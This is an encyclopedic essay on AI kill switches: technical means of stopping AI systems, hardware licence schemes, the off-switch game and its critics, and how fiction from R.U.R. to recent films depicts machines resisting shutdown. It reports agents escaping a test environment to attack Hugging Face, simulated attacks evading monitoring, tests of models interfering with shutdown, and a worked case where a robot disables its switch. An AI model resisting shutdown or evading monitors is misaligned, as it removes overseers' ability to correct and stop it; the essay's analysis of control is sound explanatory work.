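# AI kill switches in fiction and their influence on public expectations of AI control

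## What a kill switch is and what shutting down an AI system involves

A kill switch is a control meant to stop a machine immediately in an emergency. For about a century, science fiction has included stories of machine rebellion, in which manufactured beings or computers escape such control and turn on the people in charge of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers rise against their makers. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL 9000.

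Engineers, lawyers and legislators now discuss how to stop real AI systems, often in the same terms that fiction uses. Many commentators believe that fiction shapes what the public and lawmakers expect of control over AI. This claim is plausible but hard to test. Judging whether an expectation is unrealistic, or tracing it to a film, requires knowing what stopping a real AI system involves.

### The terms

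An off-switch is the ordinary means of turning a machine off, with no emergency implied. Shutdown means stopping an AI system from running, by whatever means. "Kill switch" has a narrow sense, the emergency button on a machine, and a much wider one in AI policy, where it covers any power to stop, slow or suspend a system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, uses the wide sense. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes under the bill, rather than use a physical switch. Even specialists use these terms loosely. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used "off-switch" to mean a technical, institutional and legal capacity to halt AI development.

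The narrow sense of "kill switch" is the industrial one. For *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall put the title question to several specialists. Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described the factory version as one big switch that shuts off every machine in the building. For AI, he said, the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

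An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer computes during training. To offer the model to the public, a company loads copies of the file onto many servers, often in several buildings, and passes each user's request to whichever copy is free. Switching off one server leaves the other copies working. An agent is a model connected to software that can run programs, send messages or spend money. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) states that no red button for AI exists and that there is no single plug to pull.

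*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, ranks stopping problems from easiest to hardest. An escalator is the easiest because anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so trained staff must stop the process in steps. On a railway, halting one train affects all the others. Agentic AI is the hardest because many companies share control of it and a capable system might resist being stopped.

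Even a simple stop button fails if nobody presses it. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. Perez concludes that a stop is more an institutional practice than a device, and the means an AI company has for stopping a system support this conclusion.

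### Ways to stop an AI system, and where they fail

The most direct method is to cut the power or the network connection. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off, such as unplugging a cable, is "probably technically trivial". He thought local measures might be enough for the incidents seen so far. One that supports his view occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

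*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that cutting both the main and backup power to a data centre also stops any important non-AI computing there. Operators could unplug only the AI servers if they keep them separate from the rest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but possibly infeasible once it has spread. To shut it down then, the authorities would first have to find out which hardware it was running on.

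Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it, so a developer that shuts down its own servers cannot stop a stolen copy or one that it published for download. The extreme case is a worldwide loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three responses to such a system after it had spread around the globe: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialised AI programs sent to hunt the rogue one. None looked reliable. In one illustrative calculation, covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse takes about 150 nuclear detonations, and the damage to power grids might harm people more than the AI. These are scenarios,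 and Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, but they show how quickly the resources a kill switch requires and the damage it causes grow with the area it has to cover.

A company can also cut off users' access while leaving the machines running. The clearest case so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. The stop worked technically, but Anthropic disputed the government's grounds for it. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

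Operators have finer controls over agents. A model only produces output, and other software acts on it using passwords and accounts that somebody granted. Once an operator revokes those, the agent can no longer act, even if the model keeps producing text. Axios describes a commercial product built on this principle, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Such controls must reliably identify who is giving the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. That system was far too easy to stop, a failure that few worried discussions of kill switches mention.

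The operator may instead stop all of the model's output by pausing the process that generates it, but it can be hard to know when to do so. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rebuilt its procedure so that an automated monitor alerts staff to an agent that appears dangerous, and staff must pause the agent unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm is false. In tests that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, however, half of forty simulated attacks escaped the company's monitoring in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight of the forty every time. Pausing a model also does not undo work it has already finished. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off is an effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, but says it may not halt a process that runs across several organisations,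 supports essential services, or has produced results that other people and systems have since acted on.

Another proposal builds the switch into the hardware. Nitzberg described to Hall a chip that stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) observes that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any "stop" command, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless it is renewed.

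*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which thousands of small circuits on each chip would each hold an allowance. The allowance would start at zero, rise when a valid licence arrives and fall with every operation. At zero, the circuit would block part of the chip's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a less restrictive version, in which a chip with an expired licence may keep running at reduced capacity.

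Most of this design's weak points are outside the chip. Thieves who took the signing keys could license anything, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently. A network failure would prevent honest users from getting new licences, so Petrie suggests making each licence last for days. But a chip could then keep running for days after the authorities decide to stop it. Nitzberg's one-minute signal avoids this delay but turns every network fault into a shutdown. The scheme would also cover only chips made with the required circuits. Axios reported that the Center for New American Security, a think tank that proposed chip licences in 2024, thought countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all of those chips carried the mechanism.

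Several of Hall's experts were more concerned with the people around a kill switch than with the hardware. "The problem is, there are people involved," Nitzberg said, because someone has to decide when to use the switch, perhaps before the facts are known. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thought that companies had no chance of making it work without policies settled in advance. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute rejected the metaphor, calling talk of a single switch "reductive". Vermeer doubted that companies would use a switch even where building one is trivial, since stopping a product costs money and gives competitors an advantage.

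Perez reports that two language models from rival laboratories coded about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked clear legal authority, while those involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical means. The database includes only reported incidents, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about AI use in general. The findings do suggest that in many ordinary cases, the problem is who has the authority to shut the system down.

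### Why a machine might resist being stopped

All of these failures can happen even if the machine is not working against its operators. The idea that a machine might work against them is older than most of the films that show it, and it has a source outside fiction.

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. People would feel greatly humbled, he said, even if they kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing was explaining why so many people dislike the thought of a thinking machine. He granted, at least for argument's sake, that turning off the power would work, and the injury he described was to human pride. Later writers often quote the line as an early warning about control, but it is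 milder in context.

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. A machine may act faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because their bodies do not report their position. The operators are able to act but lack the information they need. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

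Wiener's machine does not resist shutdown, but a later argument about goals explains why a machine might. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument with a joke: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Almost any task is easier to complete for a machine that is still running, so a machine that picks whatever action best serves its task has a reason to keep running, even if it is not conscious, feels no fear or hatred, and was never given a wish to survive.

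*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. A robot can act at once without consulting the human, announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the switch, or switch itself off. It aims to produce as much value as possible for the human but is unsure what the human values. Waiting is useful because the human's decision gives the robot information. A sensible person presses the switch only when the action would do harm, so a robot that serves this person's interests loses nothing by being stopped.

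Suppose, for example, that the robot can take an action that will gain the human 10 with probability 0.9 and lose her 20 with probability 0.1. Switching the robot off is worth 0. Let *e* be the probability that the human judges wrongly, either by stopping a good action or permitting a harmful one.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is harmful (0.1) | Expected value |
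|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who judges perfectly | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 9 − 11*e* |

Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting for a human who judges perfectly is worth 9, because the human blocks the harmful actions and allows the good ones. If the human errs at rate *e*, stopping good actions lowers that value by 9*e* on average and permitting harmful ones lowers it by 2*e*, which leaves 9 − 11*e*. Waiting is therefore better than acting only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. A human who errs one time in ten is still worth waiting for (7.9 against 7). With one error in four, waiting is worth only 6.25, and a robot that maximizes expected value will bypass the switch because it calculates that doing so is better for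 the human.

The robot's doubt matters as much as the human's competence. If the robot were certain that the action was good, acting would be worth 10 and waiting would be worth 10(1 − *e*), so any chance of human error would be a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes, in a later version of the game, that a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch when the human is fallible.

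Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a robot should not always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. They also point out that a robot too unsure of what people want will not know which action to propose. Their model covers a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they note, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

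It is disputed how much this tells us about real systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the move from "running longer helps with most goals" to "dangerous machines will resist shutdown" skips several steps. A machine may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, which changes what a sensible agent should do next. Thorstad compares such a machine to a dog that drops something foul when told to, even though it would rather eat it. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats resistance as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a system whose makers failed to instil that respect. Thorstad argues that those who fear such a system must spell out and defend the assumption that it will care little about what people want. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some leading models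 would interfere with shutdown in artificial settings, but, as Perez and Thorstad both caution, they did not show that such behaviour is common or that it would occur with a catastrophe at stake.

### How fiction could influence expectations

There is a serious argument that a machine would resist being shut down, so a person who expects this did not necessarily get the idea from films. A resemblance between a belief and a film is weak evidence of influence without an explanation of how the story could have affected people's expectations or the machines themselves. There are at least four ways this could happen, and each requires different evidence.

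One way fiction may influence expectations of AI control is by changing people's beliefs. According to cultivation theory, long exposure to a kind of media shifts people's beliefs towards the world it shows. If this applies to stories about AI, people who watch many stories of machine rebellion should think loss of control more likely than people who watch few. Researchers can use a survey to look for that difference but cannot easily explain it, because people who already worry about AI may seek out such films. Priming is a much shorter effect, in which bringing an idea to mind just before a question may affect the answer. An interviewer who mentions a killer robot and then asks about AI safety may record an opinion that lasts only a few hours.

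Fiction might shape how people picture AI without changing what they believe about it. A narrative template is a familiar plot that people use to picture events they have not experienced. Someone who finds a robot uprising absurd can still imagine one machine in one room with one switch when asked about stopping an AI. Axios quotes President Trump promising that people would always have something to stop robots with: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." That picture fits a factory far better than a network of data centres, although nothing in the remark shows that it came from a film. Wiener openly used templates to explain automation to the readers of *Science*. He chose the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it, and "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story of wishes granted too literally.

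People can also use stories in politics to recommend or ridicule a measure. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) described a scenario in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control, and said similar science fiction scenarios had inspired the AI Kill Switch Act. The article shows how an opponent framed the bill, but it is poor evidence of the bill's origin. DW reported that the bill's sponsors introduced it a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the Hugging Face incident, and industry used the term "kill switch" long before anyone applied it to AI.

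Fiction could also affect how hard AI systems are to control without changing what people expect of them. Language models learn from large collections of text, which include novels, scripts and fan discussions about computers that refuse to be turned off. A model trained on this text could in principle imitate this refusal when its own situation resembles the plot.

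## What happens to the switch in stories of machine rebellion

In some stories of machine rebellion, nobody has a kill switch. In others, the machine defends the switch, or the switch works but someone suffers as a result. This section covers works that critics and journalists often return to, so their plots are ones people are likely to know, but they don't represent science fiction as a whole.

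### No switch within reach

The robots in *R.U.R.* have no power supply to cut, because their factory makes them from an artificial living substance. The managers' only means of control is the stamping mill, where they destroy defective robots one at a time. Helena, the general manager's wife, saves a defiant robot called Radius from the mill, and he later leads the attack on the factory. By then robots far outnumber people, and governments have armed many of them as soldiers. The besieged managers electrify the fence around their house, but the robots capture the power station and cut the current. The robots kill all the humans except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do, but they cannot make more robots because Helena has burned the formula. Two robots then fall in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

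In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the switch is on another planet. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They apply the last part so strictly that people may no longer drive, play sport or do any work with a risk in it, though no machine in the story is angry or disobedient. Their inventor, Sledge, knows that one central installation on the planet Wing IV runs every humanoid. He has tried to destroy it before, and he tries again from a rented room with a long-range weapon he has built in secret. The humanoids have already shielded the installation, so the weapon does nothing. They operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up contented. His landlord, Underhill, assures the humanoids that he is happy too, to avoid the same operation.

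In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the humans give up the switch on purpose. Charles Forbin designs a computer to run the American nuclear arsenal and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can sabotage it, which also leaves him unable to shut it down. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and one destroys a Soviet oil complex before the governments restore it. Technicians later try to overload Colossus, and it has them executed. The military tries to disarm the missiles secretly during maintenance, and Colossus detonates two warheads in their silos. At the end of the film, Colossus announces that it will rule the world for humanity's own good and predicts that Forbin will come to love it, but Forbin says he never will.

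### The machine defends the switch

In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers join the computers of 96 billion planets into a single machine, and one of them asks it whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now. The man who turned it on jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", broadcast in March 1968, develops the same idea over fifty minutes. Starfleet installs a computer called M-5 to run the starship *Enterprise* with a skeleton crew. Captain Kirk has the authority to disconnect it, and he gives the order after M-5 destroys a harmless unmanned freighter. M-5 surrounds itself with a force field and draws power directly from the ship's engines, killing the crewman who has gone to unplug it. Two officers then spend hours cutting a control circuit before learning that M-5 no longer used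 it for control and was sending signals through it as a decoy. During a war game, M-5 attacks four friendly ships with real weapons and kills everyone aboard one of them.

M-5's inventor, Richard Daystrom, copied the patterns of his own mind into it, and it shares his beliefs about right and wrong. This conscience is the only reason Kirk can persuade M-5 to stop after the switch has failed. He gets it to agree that it has committed murder and that the penalty for murder is death, and it shuts itself down. This leaves the *Enterprise* defenceless in front of the surviving ships, whose commander decides not to fire.

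One of the most famous attempts to switch off a fictional computer happens off screen. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed robot from the future describes it to Sarah Connor. Cyberdyne Systems develops a new kind of processor and becomes the main supplier of military computers. Its computers fly American bombers without crews and perform perfectly, so Congress funds Skynet, a system that takes over strategic defence from humans. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns very quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Skynet then launches nuclear missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die, and the survivors fight a long war against its machines.

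Skynet has not harmed anyone when its operators try to shut it down, and their attempt starts the war. The first film, *The Terminator* (1984), tells it differently. A soldier from the future says only that the defence computers "got smart" and decided to exterminate everyone, and he doesn't mention an attempt to shut them down. In ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (July 2026), Associated Press critics looked back on AI films and merged the two versions, giving the attempt to pull the plug as the premise of Cameron's films in general. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the heroes race to reach Skynet's central computer and discover that there isn't one. Skynet is software running on computers all over the world, and nobody can shut it down.

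*Terminator 2*, in which Skynet starts a nuclear war to avoid being switched off, also contains a shutdown that goes well. Sarah and her allies destroy Cyberdyne's research before Skynet exists, but the last dangerous chip is in the reprogrammed robot's head. The robot cannot destroy itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel, and she presses the button to do it.

### When switching off is dangerous, or has a price

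In *WarGames* (1983), a film that President Reagan watched and asked his generals about, unplugging the computer could start a nuclear war. The US military has put the computer in charge of launching its missiles after a drill showed that many missile officers would not turn their launch keys. A teenager breaks into the system, thinking it is a collection of games, and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer does not distinguish the game from reality and begins searching for the codes to launch real missiles. A general tells his staff to unplug it, but the engineer in charge answers that the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of the command centre and launch. The teenager instead has the computer play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then runs through every nuclear strategy it knows, finds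 that none produces a winner, and stops.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* reached cinemas less than a month after the M-5 episode aired. HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts remove the part, test it and find nothing wrong with it. Mission control tells them that an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

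Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect it if it turns out to be wrong. HAL operates almost everything on board, so they would have to cut off its higher functions and leave the automatic systems running. They also do not know how HAL would react, because no one has ever disconnected a computer of its series. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips through the pod's window.

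When Poole goes outside to put the old part back, HAL turns his pod on him and leaves him drifting in space without air. Bowman takes a second pod to recover the body, and while he is out, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. Bowman, who has left his helmet behind, gets in by blasting himself through the vacuum into an emergency airlock.

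In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Bowman has to disconnect HAL by hand because there is no off button. He floats into a small red room lined with memory units and releases them one at a time with a hand tool, which takes several minutes. HAL admits to some poor decisions and promises to do better. It asks him to stop, then says it is afraid and can feel its mind going. It recites where and when it became operational and sings "Daisy Bell", more and more slowly, until its voice gives out. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman learns the real purpose of the mission, which HAL already knew.

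The disconnection succeeds as engineering because the ship keeps working without HAL, which is close to what Eran Kahana meant by degrading a system safely. But four people have died by then, Bowman is alone, and the scene makes him look like someone killing a frightened patient. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018), a study of AI in the popular imagination, describes HAL as turning from a benign assistant into "a murderous psychopath". That leaves out HAL's motive, since it kills nobody until it learns that the crew may disconnect it. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, explains the motive. HAL's orders to keep the mission secret conflict with its duty to report accurately, and because it has never slept, it believes disconnection is death. In the sequel *2010* (1984), HAL's designer tells it the truth, that the ship will be destroyed, and HAL does its job to the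 end.

### A restraint built into the machine

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), restraints on AI are already in place at the start, whereas most of these stories end with them. The law forbids an AI to make itself more intelligent, and an international force called the Turing police enforces it. A character explains that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Wintermute, an AI that belongs to a rich family's company, has a compulsion to merge with its other half, an AI called Neuromancer, but is physically built so that it cannot.

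Wintermute cannot remove the restraint, so it hires people who can. It recruits a burnt-out hacker, Case, by repairing his nervous system and planting sacs of poison in his blood, which it will neutralise only if he succeeds. When three Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them with gardening robots. Case's crew breaks into the family's home in orbit, runs a Chinese virus against the AIs' defences and gets one of the owners to speak the password. The two AIs merge and spread through the whole computer network. Little changes for the humans, and the new being is more interested in another of its kind near Alpha Centauri. The novel is unusual in presenting control as a matter of law, policing and passwords, and the people who defeat those controls are criminals with their own reasons for taking the job.

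### Films since 2023

Recent films have changed who holds the switch. In *The Creator* (2023), the United States has banned AI after a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles and is hunting down robots that live peacefully among people in Asia. An American soldier goes to find the robots' secret weapon, a robot child who can turn off other machines from a distance. The switch now belongs to a machine, which uses it against weapons controlled by humans. The soldier changes sides, and he dies helping the child destroy the space station from which the Americans are bombing the robots. Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* contrasts this plot, in which humans set out to wipe out their opponents, with *The Terminator*, and says that recent films tend to make even villainous machines sympathetic.

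*Companion* (2025) has the most reliable off-switch of these films, but the story invites the audience to want the control to fail because the wrong person has it. Iris does not know that she is a robot. Her boyfriend, Josh, has rented her, sets her intelligence on a phone app and can put her to sleep by telling her to. He has also tampered with her safety settings so that she will kill a rich man he wants to rob. She kills the man when he assaults her, then escapes with the phone and sets her intelligence to the maximum. After a technician frees her from Josh's control, she kills Josh too.

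*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is closer to the older pattern. An AI called the Entity has spread through the world's networks and is taking over countries' nuclear arsenals one by one. It plans to wait out the war in a secure data vault in South Africa. The agent Ethan Hunt retrieves its original source code from a sunken submarine and combines it with malware written by a colleague. The Entity flees into a storage device, which another member of the team pulls out within a fraction of a second. Although the Entity had spread worldwide, the team can defeat it only once it is confined to one small object.

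These films have probably not had the reach of the older ones. Personal View's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?*, drawing on The Hollywood Reporter, names the latest *Mission: Impossible*, *M3GAN 2.0* and *Tron: Ares* as AI-villain films that flopped. However, a film can lose money and still have an audience of millions.

### What the plots have in common

The machine usually occupies one place. M-5 sits in an engine room and HAL's mind is in a closet. Even Wing IV and Colossus's mountain are single sites that somebody could in principle destroy. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) provide some wider evidence in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They chose 115 fictional AIs with help from science fiction experts and scored each from 0 to 1 on traits such as how connected it is to a network. A cluster analysis sorted the AIs into four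 groups. The 25 in the "infrastructure" group, including Skynet and Wintermute, had an average network score of 0.98. The other 90, including HAL, fell into groups averaging 0.11 or less. The earliest story in the infrastructure group dates from 1970, and the group's average date is 1994. Networked AI therefore appeared fairly late, and someone whose idea of AI comes from the classics will mostly have met machines in a single place that a person could walk up to.

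Another common element is a sudden awakening. Goode finds that the best-known stories share a machine that becomes self-aware and turns on its creators, along with a tipping point after which people no longer control what they have made. Skynet, which becomes self-aware at a time given to the minute, fits this pattern well. Other cases fit less well, since HAL already speaks of itself as conscious when the audience first meets it, the humanoids never awaken, and the computer in *WarGames* only does what it was built to do.

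Many of the machines want to survive, but sometimes only as a means to another goal. HAL says it locks Bowman out to protect the mission, much like Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. M-5 argues that it must survive to protect people. Both illustrate the theoretical argument that a machine may resist shutdown because being turned off would keep it from achieving its goal. Skynet illustrates this less well because it goes from awareness to mass killing in one step.

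Finally, in the stories where the humans win, a hero stops the machine. Kirk, Bowman and the teenager in *WarGames* are all present, know that the machine has gone wrong and need nobody's permission to act. This is the assumption furthest from the real cases in the previous section, where it was often unclear who could order a stop. No one in these films hesitates because a shutdown would cost the company money. The three stories with no switch in reach portray individuals less favorably, and in *Colossus* the institutions make their mistake in the first ten minutes.

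### How typical rebellion is

AI characters in films are villains about half the time, and that share has held steady for seventy years, according to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*. This newsletter analysis is the largest count, and its writer trained a model to sort more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. It also found AI characters in nearly 15% of mainstream films of the present decade. Neither it nor the smaller counts support the common belief stated in the title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). The newsletter gives no error rate for the model, and sorting characters into friend and foe is crude when a film like *Terminator 2* has one of each, but the result would have to be badly wrong for "almost always" to be true.

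Smaller studies had similar results. *Robots in movies* (2024), a content analysis of 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, found that the robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent, with the sociable ones slightly more common. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages with similar vocabulary from the Internet Movie Database synopses of 113 films. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", contained 27% of the passages that the software could classify, and "support" contained 22%.

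Those percentages are shares of text, not of films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more. The antagonist group consists largely of the *Terminator* series, and its typical words are "grab", "door", "shoot" and "truck". The support group is mainly *Star Wars*. The software in effect grouped the text by type of action, such as car chases or space battles, and the researchers supplied the moral labels. The study does show how far a few franchises dominate the material.

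In Osawa and colleagues' sample, all four groups of AIs have an average friendliness above the midpoint of the scale. The group that includes HAL scores lowest, at 0.56, the infrastructure group, which includes Skynet, scores 0.82, and human-like robots score highest, at 0.84. But the experts picked works for their variety and originality, which made repeats of a familiar plot less likely to be included, and 93 of the 115 AIs first appeared in novels, so the sample is better evidence of what science fiction writers have thought of than of what cinema audiences have seen.

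Rebellious machines are not always villains. Hammele's study of Western films from the 1970s to the 2010s, which SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) summarizes, divides them into three kinds of plot. Machines are evil in threat stories and good in liberation stories, while relationship stories are more ambivalent. In a liberation story, the audience supports the machine that escapes its owners, as in *Companion*. A count of villains would omit that machine, although audiences also learn from its story that machines slip out of human control.

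In the widely cited paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others is paired with the fear of an uprising. The other fears are of losing one's identity, becoming redundant, and people no longer needing each other. In their account, whether a hope becomes a fear depends on control. The paper does not measure how many stories fall into each category, so it does not show how common uprisings are.

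The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (December 2018) likewise puts control at the centre. It reports on four workshops with more than 150 experts and concentrates on the English-speaking West. Its only large-scale evidence is an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, which found that control or the loss of it kept recurring in films about AI. It attributes frightening stories to the need for conflict, since a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull, and to studios' preference for financing films that resemble earlier successes.

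*Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), a study for Wikimedia Europe, suggests that rebellion is a less prominent theme in these films than how human the machines seem. Students at SWPS University in Warsaw, who had no special interest in rebellion, watched 51 films and 22 series or episodes made between 1927 and 2022 and noted the themes in each. Their table lists the themes by decade, and its entries add up to 113 for the humanising of machines, 40 for power relations and 23 for cooperation and conflict. The students stress that the sample, which they chose partly from popularity rankings and partly by hand, is not representative. The categories also reflect the interests of Wikimedia Europe, which wanted material for digital rights campaigns, according to EDRi's *New report unravels AI narratives in sci-fi cinema and TV* (2024).

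None of these studies reports how often characters try to switch the machine off, or how often it works. Claims that films have taught the public to expect a kill switch, or to expect it to fail, are generalizations from a few famous scenes.

Friendly machines are also among the most popular characters in the genre. Goode lists WALL-E and Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, as exceptions to the uprising plot, and Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories partly in reaction to that plot. *WALL-E* (2008) also contains a switch that works. The autopilot of a giant spaceship has secret orders never to return to Earth and fights the captain to enforce them, until he struggles to his feet and switches it from automatic to manual. No character mourns it. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) reviewed nine films with at least 200,000 votes each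 on the Internet Movie Database and linked pessimism about technology to the live-action dystopias. The audience's age may therefore matter as much as the period, since viewers who grew up on animated films have seen different robots.

Japanese fiction is usually said to portray friendlier machines than Western fiction does. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced a workshop report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a plump robot cat who looks after a schoolboy. The report suggests that Japanese fiction shows AI more often as a friend or tool than as a servant, and cites Mighty Atom (Astro Boy in English), whose manga series ran from 1952 to 1968. This is expert opinion based on well-known characters. Osawa and colleagues had 55 Japanese and 52 American fictional AIs in their sample, but they averaged the two countries' scores together,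 so their figures can't show whether the countries differ.

Tetsujin-28, one of the Royal Society's Japanese examples, is a giant robot from a 1950s manga. It has no will of its own and acts only on commands from its remote control. A boy detective normally has the remote, but criminals keep trying to steal it. The robot cannot rebel, so the danger comes entirely from whoever holds the remote.

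## Asimov's Three Laws and the idea of control by built-in rules

Unlike Tetsujin-28 with its remote, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories carry the control inside them, as rules that their makers build into their brains. The Three Laws, in order of priority, are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
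3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (1941), and all three appeared in "Runaround", published in the magazine *Astounding* in March 1942. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating the laws, while Campbell thought they were implicit in Asimov's earlier stories. Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains, a term *Star Trek* later borrowed for Data, who has an ethical program instead of the laws.

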